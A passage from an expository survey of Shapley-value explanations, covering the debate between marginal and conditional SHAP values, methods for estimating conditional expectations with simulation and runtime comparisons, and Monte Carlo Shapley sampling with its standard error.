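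More sampling would not make the two columns match. Even with unlimited background rows and every coalition, Kernel SHAP returns 1 and 0, so for someone who wanted 0.6 and 0.4, each feature's value would be off by 0.4.

### The argument for marginal values

Lundberg and Lee present the marginal version as an approximation, but Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the marginal version is the right quantity and the conditional definition is a mistake.

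They separate a feature in the world from the number that goes into the model. A worker's experience normally equals the number in the "experience" box of a form, but we can type anything into the box. Typing 40 there does not change the number in the "age" box, although people who have really worked for 40 years tend to be older. If we set the inputs in $S$ to $x_S$ in this way and leave the others distributed as usual, the model's average output is

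$$E\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Here $Y$ is the model's output, and "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable instead of observing it. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The equation holds however strongly the features depend on each other. We don't need to know which real-world features cause which, only that the model's inputs determine its output. On this view, Kernel SHAP computes the right quantity, although the reason given for it is wrong. Janzing and colleagues say they wrote partly to stop others from "improving" Kernel SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

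Their main example against conditional values is again $f(x) = x_1$, with two binary features that are always equal. A prediction of 1 is 1/2 above average, and conditional values give each feature 1/4. The dummy axiom does not prevent this because feature 2 is not a dummy in the game. Although the model ignores it, knowing its value changes the expected prediction.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect on real data. They trained a lasso regression, a linear model that sets many of its coefficients to zero, on ten features of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, but the conditional values for the other seven features were also nonzero. They worry that someone might deliberately leave a sensitive feature out of a model, see a large SHAP value for it, and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

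The size of the effect in that experiment is partly due to a crude estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi averaged over training rows that matched the patient's known values, exactly or within a small tolerance, and few rows match on continuous measurements. But the 0.4 in the two-feature example involves no estimation, so unused features would get credit even if the distribution were known exactly.

### The argument for conditional values

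Aas and colleagues point out that features in observational data are very rarely independent, and that Kernel SHAP's explanations may be very wrong when features are dependent, even for a linear model. By "wrong" they mean far from the Shapley values defined by conditional expectations. Their experiments can therefore show which estimator comes closest to those values, but not whether explanations should be based on them.

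A better objection to assuming independence is that it requires running the model on impossible inputs, such as a 25-year-old with 40 years of experience. No such worker appears in the data, so training doesn't constrain the model's output for one. The salary model gave a sensible answer because it happened to be a simple sum, but a neural network might return almost anything, and that output would be used to calculate the explanation.

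Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, turn this into a sharper point about models that behave identically on real data. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and compare three models at $(1,1)$:

| Model | Marginal values | Conditional values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $10x_1 - 9x_2$ | 10 and −9 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

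Both features have a mean of 0, as before. All three models make the same prediction for every real case, so their marginal values differ only because the models would return different outputs for inputs that never occur.

Someone can exploit the independence assumption to hide a model's behaviour. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The second network's marginal Shapley value for sex averaged zero over the dataset, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. Kumar and colleagues describe a more deliberate attack by Slack and others, in which a model discriminates against real people but switches to innocuous predictions on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates.

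Frye and colleagues also tested explanations on synthetic data for which they knew the right answer. Each dataset had 10,000 points with 20 features. In a normal point, all the features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that are outliers, the first five features are centred on the opposite value. An isolation forest (a tree-based outlier detector) found the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest Shapley values to the first five features. A quarter of the marginal explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level, rising to two thirds at the highest. The conditional explanations failed far less often.

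The errors come from copying hidden values from background rows. If the known features are all near 0 and the background row has a hidden value of 1, the combined input mixes zeros and ones, and the forest correctly flags it as an outlier. The marginal values accurately describe how the forest responds to such mixtures, but they are a poor guide to why this particular point is an outlier among real ones, which is what a user of an outlier detector would normally want to know.

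### True to the model or true to the data

Some of these arguments concern how a model uses its inputs, and others concern what the inputs reveal about its predictions. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) conclude that neither version is right in general. They recommend marginal values for understanding a particular model, and conditional values for learning about the process that produced the data.

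Their example of the first kind is a bank's loan model. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lender LendingClub to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their means one after another, up to ten. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a model with linear log-odds, the marginal Shapley value $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$ is exactly the amount by which the log-odds fall when feature $i$ moves to its mean. The experiment therefore illustrates what marginal values measure more than it tests them. It also changes one input at a time, whereas when an applicant's income rises, other entries on the form will probably change too.

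For the second kind, Chen, Janizek and colleagues used gene expression in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes plus noise, and fitted a lasso. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. A lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so a gene that affects the response may have a coefficient of zero, and its marginal value is then zero too. They found that an elastic net, a regression whose penalty lets correlated genes share the weight, partly solved this problem with marginal values still in use. So even someone who wants to learn about the data can change the model instead of the value function.

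Frye and colleagues give further evidence that conditional values describe the data. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes/no questions about other drugs, then retrained it on each of the 1,024 subsets of questions. Averaged over the dataset, the original forest's conditional values agreed with the gains in accuracy from retraining, as the result about optimal models in the previous section would suggest, but its marginal values did not.

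Conditional values can also reveal that a model's inputs act as proxies for a feature it lacks. Chen, Janizek and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health-survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to explain, it received conditional credit because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. They suggest using this to detect bias, because a model can depend on a sensitive feature that isn't one of its inputs, but note that ordinary correlation analysis can also identify such proxies. They judge marginal values the best choice for most applications, because most people want an explanation of the model itself.

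### The objection that both versions fail

Kumar and colleagues reject both versions. They call the choice between them a "catch-22" because avoiding one version's fault means accepting the other's.

Kumar and colleagues show that conditional values depend on which columns we count as features. Suppose a model returns $x_A x_B$ for two independent features with mean zero, and we explain its prediction of 1 at $(1,1)$. Knowing only one feature leaves the expected prediction at 0, so each gets 1/2. Now add a column $C$ that is an exact copy of $B$. The predictions don't change, but $A$ now raises the expected prediction from 0 to 1 whenever $B$ or $C$ comes before it, which happens in two thirds of the orders. $A$'s share rises to 2/3, and $B$ and $C$ get 1/6 each. If $B$ were a sensitive feature and $C$ a harmless one that matched it perfectly, two auditors who listed different columns would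 report different numbers for the same model. One proposed solution is to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a copy gets nothing. Kumar and colleagues regard the need for such causal knowledge as a serious limitation.

They object to marginal values for the familiar reason that computing them involves evaluating the model on inputs outside the data. A dataset might contain $x_1$, $x_2$ and an engineered feature $x_3 = x_1x_2$. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are known and $x_3$ is not, the copied value of $x_3$ almost certainly violates this equation, and the model has to extrapolate.

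Other parts of their critique apply even when the features are independent and the two versions agree. For a product of independent features with mean zero, every coalition except the full one has a value of zero, so all features get equal shares. At $(10, 0.1)$ the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 1/2, although the first feature's value is a hundred times the second's. A positive Shapley value also doesn't show which way to change a feature to raise the prediction. Take $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$ with $x$ standard normal. At $x = 1$ the prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0, so the Shapley value is 2. The function is already at its maximum there, so increasing $x$ would lower the prediction.

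Chen, Janizek and colleagues, writing partly in reply, deny that having two versions is a critical flaw, since each is meaningful for the right question. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) argue similarly, and distinguish explaining the model from explaining the result, meaning the model combined with the data.

This is a good answer to the catch-22, because a model can ignore a feature that is still informative about its output. Reporting 0 for the model's use of the feature and 0.4 for its informativeness is therefore not a contradiction. But this doesn't make the 2/3 for $A$ easier to interpret, and it doesn't address the examples with independent features. Those are objections to summarising a model with interactions in one number per feature, and no choice of value function removes them.

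### Positions since 2025

The dispute has continued, with some new arguments on both sides and a growing number of authors who want neither version.

Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, argue for conditional values because they say marginal values give misleading conclusions when features are highly dependent. Their software estimates conditional values in R and Python. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also favours the conditional version and provides confidence intervals for a measure of a feature's importance across a dataset. By contrast, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) treats the marginal version as the common form of SHAP and proposes documentation to help users such as doctors interpret it.

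In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated the version that draws each unknown feature separately as the clearest, although it creates even more implausible inputs than ordinary marginal values do. A clear explanation may still be inaccurate, since leaving out the complicated part can make it easier to read.

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) criticizes both marginal and conditional values. Its objection to marginal values is again the impossible inputs. Its objections to conditional values are easy to reproduce with $f(x) = x_1$. If we add $m-1$ exact copies of feature 1, its share of the credit falls from 1 to $1/m$. In experiments on a malware dataset, the researchers added redundant features while holding strong detectors fixed, and the credit given to the features those detectors used fell at close to this rate. An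 unused feature's credit can also change sign. If the correlation between the two features were −0.8 instead of 0.8, feature 2 would get −0.4 at $(1,1)$, for the same model and the same prediction.

Another criticism is that neither version identifies causal relationships in the world. Suppose feature 1 causes feature 2 and the model uses both. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) faults marginal values for missing the effect that feature 1 has through feature 2, and conditional values for passing credit from effects to causes. *FADO* (2026) argues that choosing between the versions cannot identify the mechanism that generated the data. In its simulations, Kernel SHAP and two variants of TreeSHAP (a fast method for tree models) gave very similar results, and all three gave substantial credit to a feature that leaked the outcome but had no causal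 effect on it.

The choice of value function may still matter despite that similarity. Kernel SHAP and one TreeSHAP variant both compute marginal values. The other variant is meant to estimate conditional values, but Jullum and colleagues describe it as often severely biased, and Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP roughly followed the marginal explanation in their drug-use data.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects models whose SHAP scores are misleading and calls for researchers to reassess the main conclusions of studies that relied on the SHAP package. Sarpong and Commey, who hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions, ask only that every study report the ones it made. For SHAP, this would clear up which values a study computed, because Lundberg and Lee's paper defines conditional values but estimates marginal ones. Jullum and colleagues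 find that almost all the available packages compute only marginal values, so a study that quotes the conditional definition and then runs standard software has probably reported the marginal values of 1 and 0, not the conditional values of 0.6 and 0.4.

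## Estimating the conditional expectation from data

The obvious way to estimate a conditional expectation is to average the model's predictions over the training rows that share the explained instance's known values. This works with a few yes/no features and plenty of data, but it usually fails with a continuous feature because no training row has exactly the same value.

We could accept near matches instead. Suppose there are 2,000 training rows and the features are independent, and for each known feature we accept the 10% of rows whose values are closest to the explained instance's. One known feature leaves 200 rows to average over, two leave 20, and three leave 2. With ten known features, we would need ten billion rows to expect a single match. If the features are dependent, somewhat more rows match, because rows that match on one feature tend to match on others. Accepting looser matches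 also gives us more rows, but they are less like the explained instance, and if we accept every row, the average is the baseline.

Practical methods estimate the conditional expectation by making assumptions about the data or the model. Some estimate the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, draw samples from it, and average the model's outputs over these samples, as Kernel SHAP does over its background rows. Others fit a regression that predicts $f(x)$ directly from the known features.

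### Gaussian distributions and copulas

The simplest method that Aas and colleagues propose assumes that the features follow a multivariate Gaussian (normal) distribution. It takes the mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training data, and splits both into blocks for the known features $S$ and the unknown features $\bar S$. Given $x_S$, the unknown features are again Gaussian, with mean and covariance

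$$\mu_{\bar S|S} = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{\bar S|S} = \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

The conditional mean is the unknown features' overall average, shifted according to how far the known features are from their own averages. The conditional covariance is smaller than the overall covariance because knowing $x_S$ removes some of the uncertainty.

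In the earlier example of two standard normal features with correlation 0.8, given $x_2 = 1$, $x_1$ has mean 0.8 and variance $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. For $f(x) = x_1^2$, evaluating $f$ at the mean gives 0.64, but the conditional expectation is $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. For nonlinear models, we therefore generally need samples from the whole conditional distribution.

The Gaussian method is quick to fit and has nothing to tune, but real features are often far from Gaussian. For a young worker, it might draw negative years of experience. If the data form two separate clusters, it might draw points from the empty space between them. It also cannot handle categorical features unless we first encode them as numbers.

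A Gaussian copula keeps the Gaussian model of how the features depend on each other, but uses each feature's own distribution. We convert each value to its percentile in the training data, then to a score, which is the standard normal value at that percentile. We apply the two formulas above to these scores, draw samples, and convert the samples back to feature values. Suppose the known feature is at its 90th percentile, which has a score of 1.28, and the scores of the two features have a correlation of 0.8. The unknown feature's score then has a mean of 1.03, which corresponds to about the 85th percentile of its training values. The samples can't include a negative number of years unless the training data do.

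A Gaussian copula can still get the dependence between features wrong. If $x_1$ is symmetric around zero and $x_2 = x_1^2$, their scores are uncorrelated, so the copula treats the features as independent although $x_1$ determines $x_2$. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) points out that a Gaussian copula also gives little probability to extreme values occurring together. Vine copulas, which combine many two-feature copulas, are more flexible but take more work to fit.

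### Weighting similar rows

For data that fit neither assumption, Aas and colleagues go back to near matches, but weight the rows by similarity instead of accepting or rejecting them. The distance between the explained instance and a background row $b$ uses only the known features:

$$D_S(x,b) = \sqrt{\frac{(x_S-b_S)^\top \Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-b_S)}{|S|}}, \qquad w_S(b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_S(x,b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

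With one known feature, $D_S$ is the difference between the two values in standard deviations. If the bandwidth $\sigma$ is 0.1, a row 0.1 standard deviations away gets a weight of 0.61, and a row 0.3 away gets 0.01. We then fill in the unknown features from each row, as in Kernel SHAP, but average the outputs with these weights:

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{\sum_k w_S(b^{(k)})\, f\big(x_S, b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big)}{\sum_k w_S(b^{(k)})}$$

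With a small $\sigma$, the estimate depends on a few close rows and is noisy. A large $\sigma$ includes less similar rows and biases the estimate towards the marginal value, which is the limit as $\sigma$ grows. Aas and colleagues either fix $\sigma$ at 0.1 or choose it with a version of the Akaike information criterion, which penalises overly flexible fits. The exact version of that search is slow because it has to be repeated for every coalition and every explained instance.

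The method can handle skewed and clustered data, but when many features are known, the data contain too few similar rows. Aas and colleagues found that it worked very well with up to about three known features, and that the Gaussian and copula methods did better with more. They therefore also tried a combination, using weighted rows for coalitions of up to three features and one of the other two methods for larger coalitions.

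### Conditional generative models

More flexible models can learn the conditional distribution without assuming its shape. A conditional inference tree, for example, repeatedly splits the training rows on the known features, using statistical tests to choose splits that separate different values of the unknown ones. To estimate $v(S)$, we find the leaf that contains the explained instance and copy unknown values from the training rows in it. The tree doesn't split on irrelevant features, so rows don't have to match on them, and it accepts categorical features. Its main weakness is that each coalition needs its own tree, so 14 features require 16,382 trees.

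A variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning (VAEAC) is a single neural network that covers all coalitions. During training, we hide random sets of features and fit the network to predict their probability distribution given the visible features. To explain a prediction, we hide the features outside the coalition and sample them from the network. Training can take a long time. Olsen and colleagues used 200 passes through the data in their simulations, but up to 40,000 on a dataset of 4,177 abalone.

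Sampling from an estimated distribution reduces the number of impossible inputs but may not eliminate them. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, tested this with two features, age and life stage, where age determines life stage. Kernel SHAP's samples included impossible combinations in 31.8% of coalitions, compared with 4.8% for samples from an estimated conditional distribution. Their own method reduced this to zero by taking such rules from the database and enforcing them, but it only helps when the dependence between features follows strict rules.

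### Predicting the model's output from masked inputs

The regression methods avoid impossible inputs because they run $f$ only on real rows. We record $f(x)$ for every training row, hide some of the features, and fit a function $g$ that predicts $f(x)$ from the rest. If $g$ minimises squared error, it estimates the conditional expectation directly.

To see why, draw a random coalition $S$ independently of the input $X$, with a positive probability for every coalition, and minimise

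$$L(g) = E\big[(f(X) - g(X_S, S))^2\big].$$

For a given coalition and given known values $x_S$, $g$ has to return the same number $c$ for every input with those values. The earlier argument about optimal retrained models applies here too, with $f(X)$ in place of the outcome $Y$:

$$E\big[(f(X)-c)^2 \mid X_S = x_S\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big) + \big(v(S)-c\big)^2.$$

The best choice is therefore $c = v(S)$. This holds for every coalition and every $x_S$, so the best possible $g$ returns $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The masking has to be independent of the data. If we hid a feature more often in rows with high predictions, $g$ would return the average over an unrepresentative group.

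Unlike retraining, this approach fits a regression to the model's output instead of the actual outcome. For the earlier model that used only feature 1, regressing its outputs on feature 2 therefore gives the conditional value of 31.2, whereas retraining gave 36.

We can fit a separate regression for each coalition, or one surrogate model for all of them. A surrogate needs an input of fixed length, so Olsen and colleagues set the hidden features to zero and add $d$ yes/no inputs that show which ones are hidden. Without these inputs, the surrogate could not distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is really zero. If we copy each training row for every coalition, 1,000 rows become 254,000 with 8 features and more than 65 million with 16. With a neural network, we can avoid this by drawing coalitions at random during training.

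In *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, Richman and Wüthrich (2023) train such a network without the extra inputs. They hide each feature with probability 1/2 and replace it with a fixed mask value. The mask values come from a real row near the centre of the data whose prediction is almost exactly the average. The network therefore has the same target for that row whether all its features are known or all are hidden. The training data also includes every complete row and an equal number of fully masked rows. If $f$ is itself a neural network with the same architecture, the new network can start from its weights.

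They tested this on a French motor insurance dataset of 678,007 policies. On held-out policies, the new network's loss was 23.847 with complete inputs, compared with 23.849 for the original model. With every feature masked, its loss matched that of predicting the average. We already know the values of these two coalitions, so the agreement shows only that the network is right in those two cases. A partly masked input could still be ambiguous, because the network receives the same input whether a feature is hidden or happens to equal its mask value.

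A regression has to be refitted for each new model $f$, but an estimated distribution of the features can be reused for any model trained on the same data.

### Simulations with known answers

To measure the error of these methods, we need data with a known conditional distribution, which in practice means simulated data. Aas and colleagues used 3 or 10 features, 2,000 training rows and 1,000 explained instances per experiment, and evaluated every coalition, so coalition sampling added no error. They measured the mean absolute error of the Shapley values across features and instances.

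With Gaussian features and a linear model, the original Kernel SHAP did well at a correlation of zero, but every other method beat it once the correlation passed 0.05. The Gaussian method was generally the best. When the three features came from two separate clusters, weighting similar rows worked best. Results were similar for boosted trees fitted to a step-shaped function. In the hardest test, Aas and colleagues fitted such a model to ten skewed, heavy-tailed features:

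| Method | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- |
| Original Kernel SHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Weighted rows | 0.307 |
| Weighted rows, then copula | 0.236 |
| Weighted rows, then Gaussian | 0.199 |

The best combination cut Kernel SHAP's error to about a sixth. The plain Gaussian method also beat the copula, even though the features were not Gaussian, so modeling the dependence between features roughly can be much better than ignoring it.

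Olsen and colleagues compared many more methods. They used eight Gaussian features, with a correlation of $\rho^{|i-j|}$ between features $i$ and $j$, where $\rho$ was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. The models ranged from plain linear regression to models with curved effects and interactions. They fitted each model to 1,000 rows and explained its predictions for 250 others.

When the features were dependent, the Gaussian and copula methods usually had the lowest errors, as expected with Gaussian data. The generative models generally came second at low and moderate dependence. At $\rho = 0.9$, they had higher errors than separate regressions, especially projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth functions of weighted sums of the features. Assuming independence worked well at $\rho = 0$ but was often the worst method at $\rho = 0.9$.

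Olsen and colleagues repeated the experiments with features from a Burr distribution, which is skewed and heavy-tailed. A method that assumed a Burr distribution performed best, VAEAC was generally second, and the Gaussian method did worse than before. For someone who doesn't know their data's distribution, VAEAC's second place is probably more informative than the Gaussian method's first place on Gaussian data.

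Separate regressions often did better when they had the same form as the model. Linear regression worked best for a linear model with dependent features, but it did badly when the model contained interactions, because it couldn't represent them.

### Running times

Olsen and colleagues also measured processor time. These are the times to explain 250 predictions of a model with curved effects and interactions, at $\rho = 0.5$:

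| Method | Fitting and drawing samples | Computing $v(S)$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | 25 s | 35 min |
| Gaussian | 1 min 23 s | 36 min |
| Conditional inference trees | 3 min 50 s | 11 min |
| VAEAC | 4 min 4 s | 35 min |
| Separate projection pursuit | 1 min 39 s | 0.3 s |
| Separate random forests | 59 min | 5 s |
| Surrogate neural network | 7 h 32 min | 2 s |

The methods in the first four rows spend most of their time running the model. With 254 coalitions, 250 instances and 250 samples for each, the Gaussian method needs 15,875,000 evaluations. These take about three seconds for a linear model, so the ranking depends heavily on how slow $f$ is. The regressions take most of their time before the first explanation, which suits a system that must explain predictions as it makes them.

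Separate regressions become impractical as features are added. For a census dataset with 14 features and 30,000 training rows, fitting and using separate random forests took more than 98 days of processor time, although much of this work can run in parallel.

### Checking the estimates on real data

On real data, we don't know the true conditional expectation, so we can't compute the error of $\hat v(S)$ or of the estimated Shapley values. Aas and colleagues compared Kernel SHAP with their combined method on a mortgage-default model with 28 features. The two methods agreed closely on two features that were almost independent of the others, but disagreed strongly on two that were not. We would expect this if Kernel SHAP were wrong about the dependent features, but it doesn't show that the combined method's values are accurate.

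The usual substitute is a measure called $\mathrm{MSE}_v$, which Frye and colleagues proposed. It is the average squared difference between the full prediction $f(x)$ and $\hat v(S)$, over held-out rows and coalitions. By the same algebra as for the surrogate,

$$E\big[(f(X)-\hat v(S))^2\big] = E\big[(f(X)-v(S))^2\big] + E\big[(v(S)-\hat v(S))^2\big].$$

The last term is the error we want. The term before it is the part of the prediction that the known features cannot determine. It is unknown, but it is the same for every method, so a lower $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ means a more accurate $\hat v$, apart from sampling error. Olsen and colleagues computed it for four datasets, each with a different type of model:

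| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes, 10 | Red wine, 11 | Census, 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Weighted rows | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate projection pursuit | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
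| Surrogate neural network | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |

The abalone measurements are very strongly correlated, and assuming independence did far worse on them than any other method in the table. The wine model was a random forest, and separate random forests explained it best. On the census data, the surrogate network scored worse than assuming independence, so accounting for dependence doesn't guarantee a better estimate if the regression is poor.

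The scores also bound the actual errors, because neither term on the right-hand side can be negative. The best methods on the abalone data have a mean squared error of at most 1.169 in $\hat v$. Independence scored 7.51 higher than they did, so its error must be at least 7.51. We can't tell whether the best methods' error is close to 1.169 or close to zero.

$\mathrm{MSE}_v$ measures errors in the value function, which do not translate directly into errors in the Shapley values. For example, if $\hat v$ is too high by the same amount for $S$ and for $S \cup \{i\}$, the marginal contribution of $i$ is still correct. Olsen and colleagues could compute both kinds of error in the simulations, and methods with a low $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ also tended to have accurate Shapley values.

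### Software and newer methods

The shapr package for R, which Jullum and colleagues describe, implements all the types of method above. It also has a method that counts frequencies when every feature is categorical, and one for time series. The regression methods can use any model from a large R modelling library. A companion package, shaprpy, provides the same methods in Python. Users have to choose a method themselves, and the package reports $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ to help them compare methods.

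It also reports a standard deviation for each Shapley value, but this covers only the uncertainty from sampling coalitions. If we use the Gaussian method on every coalition, that uncertainty is zero, but the Shapley values may still be badly wrong if the features are far from Gaussian.

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, use TabPFN to avoid the computation needed to fit a separate regression for each coalition. TabPFN is a neural network trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes a new dataset as part of its input and makes predictions without further training, so moving to another coalition only means giving it different columns. In the version of the eight-feature Gaussian simulation with curved effects and interactions, TabPFN was more accurate than the generative models at correlations of 0.5 and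 0.9, but less accurate than the methods that assumed Gaussian or similar data. Across simulated and real datasets, it was the most accurate method in most cases. It did best on smooth models. On models with jumps, it was slightly less accurate than tree-based regressions but much faster.

TabPFN still has to make predictions for every coalition, so Olsen and Christensen used only datasets with few features. It is also hard to use as a single surrogate because they limited its input to 50,000 masked rows, which is about 197 rows per coalition with 8 features but only 3 with 14.

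None of these methods gives a margin of error for $\hat v$. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* provides one for a related quantity, the share of the variance in a model's predictions that each feature accounts for over a whole dataset. It fits a copula on part of the data and computes importances on the rest. In 100 simulated datasets of 500 rows, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true importance between 91% and 96% of the time, depending on the feature. The features in that test were independent and Gaussian, so the copula was easy to fit. If the copula is wrong, the interval is centred on the wrong value. The paper bounds this bias, but the bound depends on how far the best copula of the assumed type is from the true one, which is unknown for real data.

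## Shapley sampling: averaging over random feature orders

Whichever value function we choose, there are usually too many coalitions to compute $v(S)$ for all of them. But a Shapley value is an average, and we can estimate an average from a random sample. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used this idea in their 2010 paper to explain predictions. To estimate the Shapley value of feature $i$, their algorithm repeats these steps $m$ times:

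1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Draw a random background row $b$.
3. Build an input in which feature $i$ and all the features before it in the order have the explained instance's values, and the features after it have the values from $b$.
4. Build a second input that is the same except that feature $i$ also has its value from $b$.
5. Run the model on both inputs and subtract the second output from the first.

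The estimate is the average of the $m$ differences. (In the 2010 paper, the "row" is a random combination of feature values, since that version used the uniform average.)

For example, suppose the model is $f(x) = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1x_2x_3$ and we want the Shapley value of feature 3 for the instance $(1,1,1)$. If we draw the order 1, 2, 3 and the row $(0,0,0)$, the two inputs are $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$. The model returns 12 and 6, so the difference is 6. If we draw the order 2, 3, 1 and the same row, the inputs are $(0,1,1)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The model returns 2 for both, so the difference is 0.

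### Why one row per order is enough

The value of a coalition is an average over all the background rows, so using one row looks like a shortcut that could bias the result. It doesn't, because we can write the Shapley value as a single average over all pairs of an order and a row:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!\,K} \sum_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ f\big(x_{P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}},\, b^{(k)}\big) - f\big(x_{P_i(\pi)},\, b^{(k)}\big) \Big]$$

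$b^{(k)}$ supplies the missing values. The algorithm draws every pair with the same probability, so the expected difference equals $\phi_i$. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over many repetitions.

Suppose there are two background rows, $(0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. With six feature orders, there are twelve pairs of a row and an order. Feature 3 contributes 6 in the two pairs that combine the first row with an order ending in feature 3, and 0 in the other ten. Its average contribution is 1, halfway between the Shapley values of 2 and 0 that we get from the first and second rows separately.

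Using one random row per order gives the lowest variance for a fixed number of model evaluations. Let $A$ be the variance between orders after averaging over all rows, and $B$ the average variance between rows within one order. Averaging over $r$ random rows per order reduces the variance for each order from $A + B$ to $A + B/r$, but each order takes $r$ times as many evaluations. For a fixed total number of evaluations, the variance of the estimate is therefore proportional to $rA + B$, which is smallest when $r = 1$.

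Using the same row in both inputs does help. The earlier salary model adds a worker's age to their years of experience, and the explained instance is $(60, 40)$. If age comes first and the row is $(25, 3)$, the difference is $63 - 28 = 35$, which is just the difference in age. If the first input took its experience from another row, $(55, 30)$, the difference would be $90 - 28 = 62$, and 27 of that would come from experience. Such errors would average out eventually, but they would add a lot of noise.

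Estimating conditional values requires changing the algorithm, because the distribution of the unknown features depends on whether feature $i$ is known. The two inputs, with and without feature $i$ known, can't just share a row, and each coalition needs its own estimate of the conditional expectation.

### The standard error

Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of the difference from a single draw. The average of $m$ independent draws has variance $\sigma_i^2/m$, so its standard error is

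$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

When $m$ is large, the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true value and lies within two standard errors of it about 95% of the time.

In the three-feature example with a single background row of zeros, feature 3 contributes 6 when it comes last, which happens in a third of the orders, and 0 otherwise. Its mean contribution is 2, and the variance is $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 36 - 2^2 = 8$. With 100 orders, the standard error is $\sqrt{8/100} \approx 0.28$, so the estimate will usually be between about 1.4 and 2.6. The other two features have the same variance because they also contribute 6 when they come last and 0 otherwise.

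Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws. The standard error is still 0.028 with 10,000 orders, whereas evaluating eight coalitions would have given the exact answer. Sampling is only worthwhile when $2^d$ is much larger than the number of evaluations we need for an acceptable error.

### How many samples are needed

We can turn the formula around to find the number of samples needed for an error below $e$ with a chosen probability:

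$$m = \frac{z^2 \sigma_i^2}{e^2}$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard errors for that probability, 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%. The number of features does not appear in the formula, so a model with a thousand features may need no more samples per feature than a model with ten, although it has a hundred times as many features to sample.

If the model outputs a probability, each difference is between −1 and 1, so $\sigma_i^2$ can't be more than 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used this limit in 2010 to calculate that about 65,000 samples per feature are enough for 99% of the estimates to be within 0.01 of the true values. The variance would be 1 only if the feature changed the prediction from 0 to 1 in half the draws and from 1 to 0 in the other half.

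Actual variances were much lower. Štrumbelj and Kononenko measured them for eight types of classifier on 23 datasets, with 50,000 samples per feature. This table shows the highest variance of any feature for some of the datasets, and the number of samples that the formula then gives for the same accuracy:

| Dataset | Features | Highest variance | Samples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess (synthetic) | 4 | 0.44 | 29,000 |
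| Monks2 | 6 | 0.31 | 21,000 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 0.24 | 16,000 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 0.22 | 15,000 |
| Arrhythmia | 279 | 0.03 | 2,000 |

Most features need far fewer samples than these. The average variance over all features of a model was never above 0.27, and it was at most 0.10 on most datasets.

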